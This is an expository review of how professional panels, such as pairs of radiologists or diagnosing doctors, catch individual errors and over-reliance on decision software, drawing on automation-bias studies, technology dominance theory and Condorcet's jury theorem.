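# Group deliberation among professionals as a check on individual error and over-reliance on software

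## What are collective deliberation, individual error and tool dominance?

Doctors, judges, auditors and pilots often decide difficult cases together. A panel is two or more such professionals who share responsibility for a case, and deliberation is their exchange of reasons before they reach a joint decision. The usual argument for the extra time and cost is that a colleague might catch mistakes that a person makes when working alone. Many professionals now receive a recommendation from a program before they decide, and the program is sometimes wrong. A colleague might catch that mistake too, or might accept it along with everyone else.

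A radiologist reading a scan of the arteries in a patient's brain may find that software has marked one vessel as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in the artery wall that can burst. The vessel looks like a normal loop to the radiologist, but because of the mark, the radiologist asks a colleague to help decide. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied how such marks affect radiologists working alone. Nine radiologists read twenty scans, once with the marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the commercial software had marked normal vessels. On those ten scans, the three least experienced readers were certain that no aneurysm was present in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. They also asked for a follow-up MRI 21 times with the marks, compared with 9 times without. The three most experienced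 readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way.

The same software raised the beginners' sensitivity (the share of true cases they detected) from 69% to 100%. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 81% to 66%, but the study was so small that this drop could be due to chance. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep the software and to want someone else to look at the marked vessel.

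### Four ways of bringing in a colleague

What a colleague can contribute depends on how the hospital arranges the review. In pooling, each doctor records a judgement without discussion, and a fixed rule combines the judgements, such as following up if either doctor is suspicious or going by the majority of three. In an independent second opinion, the colleague reads the scan without knowing the first doctor's verdict, and someone must still decide what happens if the two differ. In discussion to consensus, the doctors exchange reasons until they agree on one answer. In arbitration, the case goes to another professional, usually because the first two disagree.

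Real services combine these in sequence. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in Norway's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give a 1, the result is negative. If either gives a 2 or more, they discuss whether to call the woman back, and they consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree. Scotland skips the discussion, and a third reader who sees both earlier assessments decides the disputed cases.

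A second opinion is also less independent in practice than in principle. In Scottish breast screening, the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but can choose to open it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that, in 83,265 Scottish examinations, second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. The researchers could not tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and they found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. However, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* points out that a second reader who copies a decision to recall a woman removes the disagreement that would have sent her case to arbitration.

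Pooling people's answers can also give a different result from having the same people discuss them. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave logic puzzles to groups of four students. Pooling the members' first answers by confidence gave 38 errors, and a minute's discussion reduced that to 32.

### Random error and shared bias

If the two radiologists disagree about the marked vessel, their disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. Many individual errors are random, as when a tired or hurried reader misses something they would have noticed on another day. Because different people tend to make these errors on different cases, they are complementary errors, and one person can correct another.

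*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) sets out two philosophical accounts of bias, one of which defines it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. If the same training, habit or software biases two radiologists in the same way, they will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

The Norwegian data seem to show both. Screening found 3,024 cancers among 487,118 women, and in 697 of them (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. That radiologist, reading alone, would have missed the cancer, but the colleague caught it. Another 911 women developed interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, and in 735 of these cases (80.7%) both radiologists had given a normal score. Not all 735 should be counted as errors, because Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which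 only 20 to 25% of interval cancers were visible when radiologists looked back at the old images knowing that a cancer had followed. But where both readers did overlook a visible tumour, the procedure did not flag the mistake, since a case with two normal scores never reaches discussion.

Consensus meetings also missed some cancers. In 117 of the interval cancers, at least one radiologist had raised a suspicion that the meeting dismissed. Some of those suspicions may have concerned a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast, and the great majority of the 30,242 examinations dismissed at meetings were not followed by an interval cancer.

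A competent colleague who looks at a scan afresh is likely to correct much of the random error in the first reading, but not a bias that both readers share. The value of a second judge therefore depends on error correlation, the degree to which judges tend to be wrong on the same cases, and a tool that everyone consults can easily raise it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. Even so, two readers paired from that experiment would often have made the same mistake.

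### Technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published their theory of technology dominance in 1998. They wanted to know why the big professional-services firms had almost completely abandoned expert systems a decade after embracing them in the 1980s, and when such systems help or harm their users. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, restate the original theory as eight propositions.

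Four of them concern reliance, by which Arnold and Sutton mean that users incorporate a system's processes and output into their own decisions. Reliance comes in degrees and is not a fault in itself. It is high among beginners and falls as they gain experience. Experienced users rely on an aid mainly when the task is complex, when they know the aid well and when its approach to a problem is similar to their own.

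TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), an online summary, defines dominance as the state in which a decision aid, rather than its user, has primary control of the decision process. Reliance on the aid is a precondition for dominance. In a panel, tool dominance means that the software's recommendation settles the decision instead of the professionals' own assessment. In the short term, the theory predicts that novices who use an expert-level system run a higher risk of poor decisions, because the system depends on information they gather and interpret, and because they lack the knowledge to notice an unreasonable answer. When user and system are matched in expertise, reliance should improve decisions. The theory also predicts that long use of an aid erodes the user's own skill, and that knowledge grows more slowly in a field that uses such aids widely.

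The evidence for the claim about novices is fairly good. Kim's results for beginners fit this claim, as does a study by Goddard and colleagues, cited by Sutton and colleagues. In 5.2% of all cases in that study, physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that the system did not list, and the more experienced physicians were less affected. The evidence for the claim about experts is weaker. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy, and Sutton and colleagues concede that recent results for experts are more questionable. They attribute this to designs that do not let the expert and the system share control.

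Arnold and Sutton's ideal was an "electronic colleague", an aid that exchanges views with its user as one human expert does with another. But their eight propositions cover only one person working with a machine. Researchers on cockpit automation separately studied what happens when a second person is present.

### Automation bias: errors of omission and commission

Human-factors researchers, many of them studying pilots, have raised a similar concern about automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking of the evidence. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid missed it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it.

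In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directives. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave directives. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce a real event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

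Professionals also make both errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, first unaided and later with sham AI results. When the sham result was wrongly "normal", the radiologists' rate of missed cancers rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. When it was wrongly "abnormal", the rate of needless follow-up rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. Only twelve images carried a wrong result, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

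It is less clear why people do this. Blind faith does not fully explain the behavior of Skitka's students, who underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and defer to the machine anyway. The strong form does occur. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had classified a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted the finding.

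In the weak form, a colleague on the panel who examines the scan supplies the missing check. In the strong form, the first doctor has already seen the evidence, so a colleague who defers to the software in the same way, or has the same fear of a lawsuit, adds little.

### The eight patterns of reliance

Judging whether a tool helped or misled someone requires knowing what that person thought beforehand. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) based a measure of dominance on this idea in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, and Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed it further in *Under what influence*. They record the person's first judgement, the tool's advice and the final decision, and mark each as right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight combinations.

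| Pattern | First judgement | Tool's advice | Final decision | Reliance error | Name in Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | detrimental reliance |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | none | beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | none | beneficial over-reliance |
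| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | none | beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | under-reliance | detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | right | right | right | none | beneficial reliance |

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. The names in the last column don't match these definitions. There, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person had the wrong answer and took the right one from the tool.

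Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the classification in the fifth column the traditional view, and 10 of the 22 experiments in their review use it. Another 10 use a stricter count by Schemmer and colleagues, who count only 100 as over-reliance and only 010 as under-reliance. They exclude 000 and 110 because the person and the tool agreed from the start. A doctor whose wrong answer the software confirmed might have made the same error without it. The strict count better shows what the tool changed. But 000 still matters separately for panels, because a doctor whom the software has just confirmed has less reason to ask a colleague.

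Agreement with the tool measures neither error. If a tool is right on 80 of 100 cases, one panel might follow it on those 80 and overrule it on the other 20, while a second follows it on all 20 wrong recommendations and 60 of the right ones. Both agree with the tool 80% of the time, but the first panel makes no errors and the second makes 40. Agreement also doesn't show who would have given the same answer unaided. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and found agreement of up to 81%, but the patterns behind it were very different. In the MRI study, the odds of keeping a wrong first answer against correct advice were almost seven times the odds of switching to the correct answer. Counting switches towards the tool is somewhat better, but it counts switches to a wrong answer the same as switches to a right one.

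### What a safeguard has to achieve

Schemmer and colleagues' two rates are more informative. The first is how often a person accepted the tool's correction when their first judgement was wrong and the tool was right, or 011 / (011 + 010). The second is how often a person kept their first judgement when it was right and the tool was wrong, or 101 / (101 + 100). A panel that keeps its first judgement whatever the software recommends scores 0 on the first rate and 1 on the second. It is free of tool dominance but gains nothing from the software. A panel that always follows the software has the opposite scores.

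A safeguard therefore has to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from five radiology societies, likewise warns of both automation bias and algorithmic aversion, the rejection of information because it comes from a machine. The two errors may not be equally serious. Kim's readers agreed that missing an aneurysm is much worse than investigating a false one, but a panel deciding on a risky operation might consider a false positive worse than a miss.

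A panel has no single first judgement, so applying the standard to one requires choosing a baseline. Natali and colleagues used the group's own decision when the group had talked before seeing the advice, and a confidence-weighted average of the members' separate answers when it had not. The second baseline mixes the effects of the advice and the discussion, so a panel can appear to have learned from the tool when its members learned from each other.

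Most of the evidence on reliance also comes from people unlike the radiologist and the colleague. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices at the task. Skitka's participants were also students, but their overall scores indicate how much accuracy is lost by rejecting all of an imperfect aid's advice. They responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average with the aid and 83.68 without it.

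## Why should several judges err less than one, and what does a shared tool change?

One reason to consult colleagues is that when people err on different cases, a majority can outvote whoever is wrong. The French mathematician Condorcet calculated in 1785 how much accuracy a group gains this way, and most discussions of group accuracy still start from his result, the jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

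Suppose that three judges must each choose between two answers, such as "aneurysm" and "normal", and that each is right on 75% of cases. They vote without talking, and the majority decides. All three are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of cases. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%, with the 3 included because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right on 84.4% of cases. Five such judges reach 89.6%, and nine reach 95.1%.

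If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann set out the full theorem in *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry. It assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and its reliability approaches certainty. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, which is plainly true when the question is whether a patient has an aneurysm but less clear when it is whether to operate on one.

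When each judge is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, and that adding judges makes it worse. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Few professionals are wrong more often than right over a whole career, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that generally competent people can be on a particular kind of case, such as when a lying witness seems honest. If judges are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of their cases and 15% of the time on the misleading fifth, their average is still 75%, but a majority of three is right only 79.0% of the time, because voting lowers accuracy on the misleading cases.

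That example also violates the independence premise, even though the judges in it don't talk to each other. If one judge errs, the case is probably misleading, so the others have probably erred too. *Jury Theorems* lists the usual common causes: shared evidence, shared training and concepts, and even the heat or noise of the room.

Equal skill also matters. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. The best judge would do better alone, unless the voting rule gives that judge more weight.

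### When the answer is a number

Some panels estimate a quantity, such as the width of a tumour. An identity associated with the social scientist Scott Page describes what happens when they take the average:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. If a tumour is 10 mm wide and three doctors estimate 8, 12 and 13 mm, their average is 11 and the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, which average 5.67. The estimates lie 3, 1 and 2 away from 11, so the spread is (9 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 4.67. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives the group's squared error, 5.67 − 4.67 = 1.

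The identity holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the judges are independent or competent. It guarantees that the squared error of the average is no larger than the members' average squared error, though the best member may still beat the group. More disagreement is not necessarily better. If the third doctor says 16 instead of 13, the spread more than doubles, to 10.67, but the members' average squared error rises to 14.67 and the group's squared error rises from 1 to 4.

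If the three doctors see a software estimate of 12 and each moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 10, 12 and 12.5. None of them is further from the truth than before, and their average squared error falls from 5.67 to 3.42. But the group's squared error rises from 1 to 2.25, because the doctors' original errors lay on both sides of the truth and partly cancelled. If the software had said 10, the same movement would have cut the group's error to 0.25. The spread shrinks by the same amount in both cases, so losing diversity is harmful only when the tool doesn't add enough accuracy to offset the loss.

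### Can diversity beat ability?

Page has also defended the stronger claim that diversity trumps ability. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) offered a computer experiment and a theorem in support of this slogan. In *Making the Difference*, Page applied the idea to hiring and argued that organisations with diverse employees often perform best.

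Hong and Page's experiment used 2,000 points arranged in a ring, each with a value, and simple algorithms that searched for the highest one. Each algorithm had three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It looked ahead by each step in turn, moved if it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps helped. There are 6,840 such algorithms. Ten picked at random, working together, did better than the ten best. Hong and Page attributed this to the best algorithms resembling one another and so getting stuck in the same places.

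The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem was false as stated, because it also needed the condition that no two points share a value, and it was trivial once repaired. Thompson illustrated this with six algorithms and unlimited copies of each. Fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty out of 10,000 picks will almost certainly all be copies of the best algorithm, and by assumption fifty copies do no better than one. The theorem also assumes that the best algorithm sometimes fails alone and that all six together always succeed. The mixed group therefore does better, but the comparison relies on copying the best algorithm fifty times, which an employer cannot do with a job applicant.

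Thompson also reran the experiment and found that the random ten did beat the best ten. But groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group, which suggests that the random groups' advantage came from randomness.

Daniel Kuehn's reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and accuses Thompson of misunderstanding how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn concedes, however, that Thompson's point about randomisation has considerable value. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) re-examined the model in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and found it inadequate for weighing diversity against ability.

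Thompson seems to have the stronger argument about what the theorem can support. Even if the theorem were flawless, it would have little relevance to professional panels, because its algorithms can immediately check whether a new point is higher than the old one, a test that radiologists who disagree about a vessel don't have.

Condorcet's arithmetic does support the more modest claim that a weaker colleague who errs independently can improve a panel more than a stronger one who makes the same mistakes as an existing member. For example, a third judge might join two independent judges who are each right 75% of the time. If the third is also right 75% of the time but always gives the same answer as the first, the majority is still right 75% of the time. If the third is right only 60% of the time but errs independently, the majority is right 78.8% of the time. A stronger third judge who also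 errs independently would improve the result further.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Most real panels lie between full independence and exact copying. Error correlation, r, is 0 when one judge's errors are unrelated to another's, and 1 when they always err together. The effective number of judges in a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing the variance of averages. The average of n independent judgements has 1/n the variance of a single judgement. If every pair has correlation r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the panel is only as steady as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Three judges with r = 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. However many colleagues join them, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which here is 2. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a committee of a thousand with a correlation of only 0.1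 is worth about ten independent voters. For numerical estimates, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the ceilings "tend to be remarkably low".

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models classified how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. By a rougher estimate on three sets of such items, ten human annotators were also equivalent to only 4.0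 to 5.8 independent ones.

The effective number measures how steady a panel is, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three judges are each right 75% of the time, and the correlation between any two of them is r = 0.5. If all three give identical answers on a random half of cases and judge independently on the rest, their majority is right 79.7% of the time. If they instead share an outside adviser who is also right 75% of the time, and each copies the adviser on a separate random 71% of cases, the correlation is still 0.5 but the majority is right only 76.9% of the time.

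### A tool that every judge consults

The outside adviser can be software. Suppose the three judges, each right 75% of the time alone, receive the recommendation of a tool that is right 80% of the time. In each case, each judge follows the tool with probability one half and otherwise ignores it.

Each judge improves, from 75% to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 75% = 77.5%. A hospital that tested its staff one at a time would conclude that the tool works. But consider the panel:

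- When the tool is right, a judge is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5%, and the majority is right 95.7% of the time.
- When the tool is wrong, a judge is right only by ignoring it and then judging correctly, with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. The majority is right 31.6% of the time.

Across all cases, the aided majority is right 0.8 × 95.7% + 0.2 × 31.6% = 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.4% without the tool. In 1,000 cases, the majority gains 91 correct decisions on the 800 where the tool is right and loses 105 on the 200 where the tool is wrong.

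Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, supplies a formula for the correlation that such an adviser creates. Political scientists and mathematicians who study voting call the adviser an "opinion leader". If each judge follows it with probability π, the adviser is right with probability t, and the aided judge is right with probability m, then

r = π² t(1 − t) / (m(1 − m))

With π = 0.5, t = 0.8 and m = 0.775, the correlation r is 0.23, and the three judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. Three independent judges who were each right 77.5% of the time would reach 87.1% accuracy by majority vote. The improvement in individual accuracy therefore raises the panel's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and the correlation lowers it by 4.2.

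A bigger panel doesn't solve the problem. Seven aided judges reach 84.4%, no better than three unaided ones, and beyond seven the accuracy falls towards the tool's own 80%. A very large panel would be right exactly when the tool is right, which is tool dominance even though every member ignores the tool half the time. *Odds Law* states more generally that majority voting retains some error, however many voters are added, if and only if a shared cause can push the whole committee below chance. Karge's paper includes a threshold for the influence of an opinion leader, which is one third with these numbers. If the judges follow the tool on less than a third of cases, each of them is still right more than half the time when the tool is wrong, and a large enough panel will outvote it.

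Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proposed a revised theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. It assumes that, for any given margin, judges' accuracy is that far above one half at least as often as it is that far below. The shared tool violates this assumption, because accuracy is 12.5 percentage points below one half on a fifth of cases and never 12.5 points above it.

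The same tool is more useful when the judges don't see its answer. If two judges decide alone and the tool's answer counts as the third vote, both judges are right in 56.3% of cases, and the tool can't change the result. They split in another 37.5%, where the tool's vote decides the result, correctly four times in five. This panel is therefore right in 86.3% of cases, with one professional fewer. When the tool is wrong, the panel is still right 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the three judges who consulted it.

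Consulting the tool also makes unanimous agreement more common but less reliable. The three unaided judges are unanimous on 43.8% of cases and right on 96.4% of those. The aided judges are unanimous on 59.7% of cases and right on 91.6% of those. The share of all cases on which all three judges are wrong rises from 1.6% to 5.0%.

Disagreement can be a sign that a group is working well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions, although the majority will almost never be wrong.

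### Which assumptions matter

The example assumes that each case has two possible answers and that the judges are equally skilled and equally accurate on every kind of case. Their errors are independent of one another and of the tool's. Each judge decides separately and at random when to follow the tool, and is as likely to follow it when it is wrong as when it is right. The judges do not discuss the cases. The table shows the share of correct decisions as some of these assumptions change one at a time.

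| Change to the example | Three judges without the tool | Three judges who consult it | Two judges, with the tool as third vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| The tool is right on 90% of cases | 84.4% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Judges follow the tool on a quarter of cases | 84.4% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| Judges follow it on half the cases where it is right, but a quarter of those where it is wrong | 84.4% | 88.4% | 86.3% |
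| Judges alone are right on only 60% of the cases where the tool is wrong, but still on 75% overall | 83.7% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| On a random half of cases, the judges' own answers are identical (r = 0.5) | 79.7% | 80.2% | 80.6% |

Small changes in the assumptions remove the loss from consulting the tool. The loss disappears once the tool's accuracy passes 82.3%. It also disappears if the judges are slightly discerning. If they follow the tool on 43% of the cases where it is wrong, instead of 50%, they match the unaided panel. With somewhat more discernment, consulting the tool beats giving it a separate vote. If the judges already shared many of their errors, they had less independence to lose, and the aided panel does slightly better than the unaided one.

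The advantage of the separate vote depends on where the tool errs. If it fails mainly on cases that people also find hard, two judges and a tool do no better than three judges. A panel also can't count on a second program to supply another independent vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older language models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models. Spiro found no sign that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT launched, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

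An experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital can be used to check two of the assumptions, independence and blind following. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical trainees classify 30 lung scans as benign or malignant, some of them with an AI system that was right on 25 of the 30. The researchers then calculated the majority answer for every possible group of three trainees. These groups never met, so the results don't reflect any discussion.

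The trainees' errors were not independent even without the AI. Unaided trainees were right 67.8% of the time and their trios 70.5%, whereas trios with independent errors would have reached 75.6%. Trainees who used the AI while reading the scans were right 75.5% of the time and their trios 82.6%, close to the 84.9% expected if errors were independent. Much of the trios' improvement came from the AI being far more accurate than the trainees. In the model above, their trios would also have reached about 82% if the trainees had blindly followed the AI on half the cases.

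The trainees did not follow the AI blindly, however. They overrode it 66.7% of the time when it was wrong and only 22.8% when it was right. If they had blindly followed it on half the cases, they would have been right on about 34% of the scans it got wrong, about half the rate that He and colleagues observed. But the AI got only five scans wrong, and trainees may find those scans easy.

A third group of trainees had the AI only during a 25-minute workshop and read the 30 scans without it. Individually they scored 71.0%, better than the trainees who never had the AI. But their trios reached only 73.3%, 6.4 points below the benchmark for independent judges. The shortfall for trainees who never had the AI was 5.1 points. Learning from the same tool seems to have made the third group's errors slightly more alike, even when they no longer had it.

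## Are groups of professionals more accurate than individuals?

Most of the evidence that several doctors diagnose better than one comes from studies of pooling, such as the lung-scan experiment with trios of trainees. Far fewer experiments had people discuss a case and agree on an answer, and many of those used students. In almost all of these studies, participants had no advice from software, so the results show what colleagues add without it.

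### Merging ranked lists of diagnoses

Votes are easy to pool when there are only two possible answers. A doctor who sees a breathless patient has dozens of diseases to consider, and will often name several in order of likelihood. A common way to merge such lists gives each doctor's first diagnosis one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Adding up the points for each disease produces the group's own ranked list. Here is an invented example with three doctors:

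| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | second (1/2) | first (1) | second (1/2) | 2.00 |
| Heart failure | third (1/3) | not listed | first (1) | 1.33 |
| Pneumonia | first (1) | not listed | not listed | 1.00 |

The group's first choice is pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, although two of the three doctors ranked something else first. A vote on first choices alone would have ended in a three-way tie.

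*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) applied this rule to 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. Doctors and students write up cases from their own practice there for others to solve. For each case, the researchers drew ten people's answers at random. They used one as the individual's answer and formed groups of two to nine from the rest. An answer was correct if its top three diagnoses included one that the case's author had in mind. Individuals were right on 62.5% of cases, groups of two on about 75%, groups of five on about 80% and groups of nine on 85.6%.

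Part of this gain could come from the scoring. A person could submit as few as one diagnosis, while a group's merged list will usually fill all three places, so the group often had more chances to be right. But when Barnett and colleagues used only each person's first diagnosis and the group's top answer, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

*Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same cases, so it is not independent confirmation, but it does correct a weakness in the earlier study. There, a researcher who knew the correct diagnoses had decided by hand which answers matched them. Different wordings of the correct diagnosis counted as one answer, but different wordings of a wrong diagnosis did not, which split the support for wrong answers. In the 2023 study, a program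 instead matched every answer, right or wrong, to an entry in a standard dictionary of medical terms. The program could identify the correct diagnosis in 1,333 of the cases. Single diagnosticians were right on 46% of these and groups of ten on 76%. Both figures are lower than Barnett's, probably because the program accepted only exact matches and discarded answers it could not identify, but the gain from pooling is no smaller.

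### Can numbers replace expertise?

Barnett and colleagues also compared groups with specialists. On 166 cases, 54 specialists working in their own field were right 66.3% of the time. Merged lists from two non-specialists were right 77.7% of the time, and merged lists from nine were right 85.5% of the time. But these cases are a poor test of whether a hospital without a cardiologist could ask several general doctors instead, because expertise made little difference on them. The specialists were only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than single non-specialists, and senior physicians were no more accurate than doctors still in training.

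*The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) found that medical students' pooled diagnoses were much more accurate than their individual ones. In the study, 285 students each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, choosing which examinations to run, interpreting the results and picking from a list of 20 diagnoses. On average, they were right 55% of the time. The researchers then used a computer to form random groups and tested three rules: following the most common answer, the most confident member or the most senior member. Following the more confident of two students raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. The confidence rule worked best in groups of up to four. In larger groups, the most common answer did better, and with five students it raised accuracy by 22 points, to about 77%. Twenty specialists who took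 the same test averaged 94%, so one specialist would usually have been a better choice than five pooled students.

The 22-point gain is far more than Condorcet's arithmetic gives for a choice between two answers. Five independent judges who are each right 55% of the time would be right only 59% of the time by majority vote. With 20 possible diagnoses, the students who were wrong could split their votes among many answers, and the correct one needed only more votes than any other. Pooling therefore helped even with the hardest patient, whom only 36% of the students diagnosed correctly.

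The correct diagnosis was the most common answer for all six patients, which is why groups of 25 students came close to a perfect score. Pooling their answers would not have helped if most of the mistaken students had given the same wrong diagnosis. Kämmer and colleagues call a case "wicked" if the most popular answer is wrong. Larger groups do worse on these cases, just as they do on misleading cases with two possible answers. How often doctors meet wicked cases in practice is unknown.

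The pooling studies probably contain too few difficult or unusual cases. The emergency test used patients with typical symptoms. On the Human Diagnosis Project, an expert panel selected the cases and users could flag unclear ones for removal. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that this may have excluded very difficult or rare diseases. Every case already had a known answer, and someone had already chosen which findings to record. The users were volunteers, and almost 80% were students or doctors in training.

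Pooling seems to work for fully qualified doctors too. Blanchard et al. (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, pooled diagnoses from 260 general practitioners who read cases and 30 who saw actors playing patients, though some of these doctors had help from decision-support software.

### Pairs who discuss a case

*Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on discussion. The researchers randomly assigned 88 fourth-year students to diagnose the same six simulated patients, 28 of them alone and 60 in pairs. The pairs were right on 67.8% of cases and the individuals on 50.0%. The two groups had scored about the same on a test of relevant knowledge, and the pairs ran no more examinations than the individuals, so the pairs probably interpreted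 the results better.

A pair could also do better because it is more likely to include a strong student. To test this, Hautz and colleagues paired up the students who had worked alone and took the more confident student's answer. These simulated pairs were right on 56.7% of cases, 11 percentage points below the real pairs, so in this experiment at least, discussion worked better than choosing the more confident answer.

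Pairs were also slower, taking 4 minutes 27 seconds per case compared with 2 minutes 25 seconds for an individual. Counting both students' time, a pair spent almost four times as long on each case. Three or four students could have given separate opinions in the same total time, so a fairer comparison would have been between a pair and the pooled opinions of three or four individuals.

The pairs were also more confident, with an average rating of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 5.9 for individuals. They were more confident even when they were wrong (6.1 compared with 5.3), and their ratings were no better a guide to which answers were right. A third person might learn more from the gap between the two partners' ratings, which averaged 1.8 points when the pair was wrong and 1.2 when it was right.

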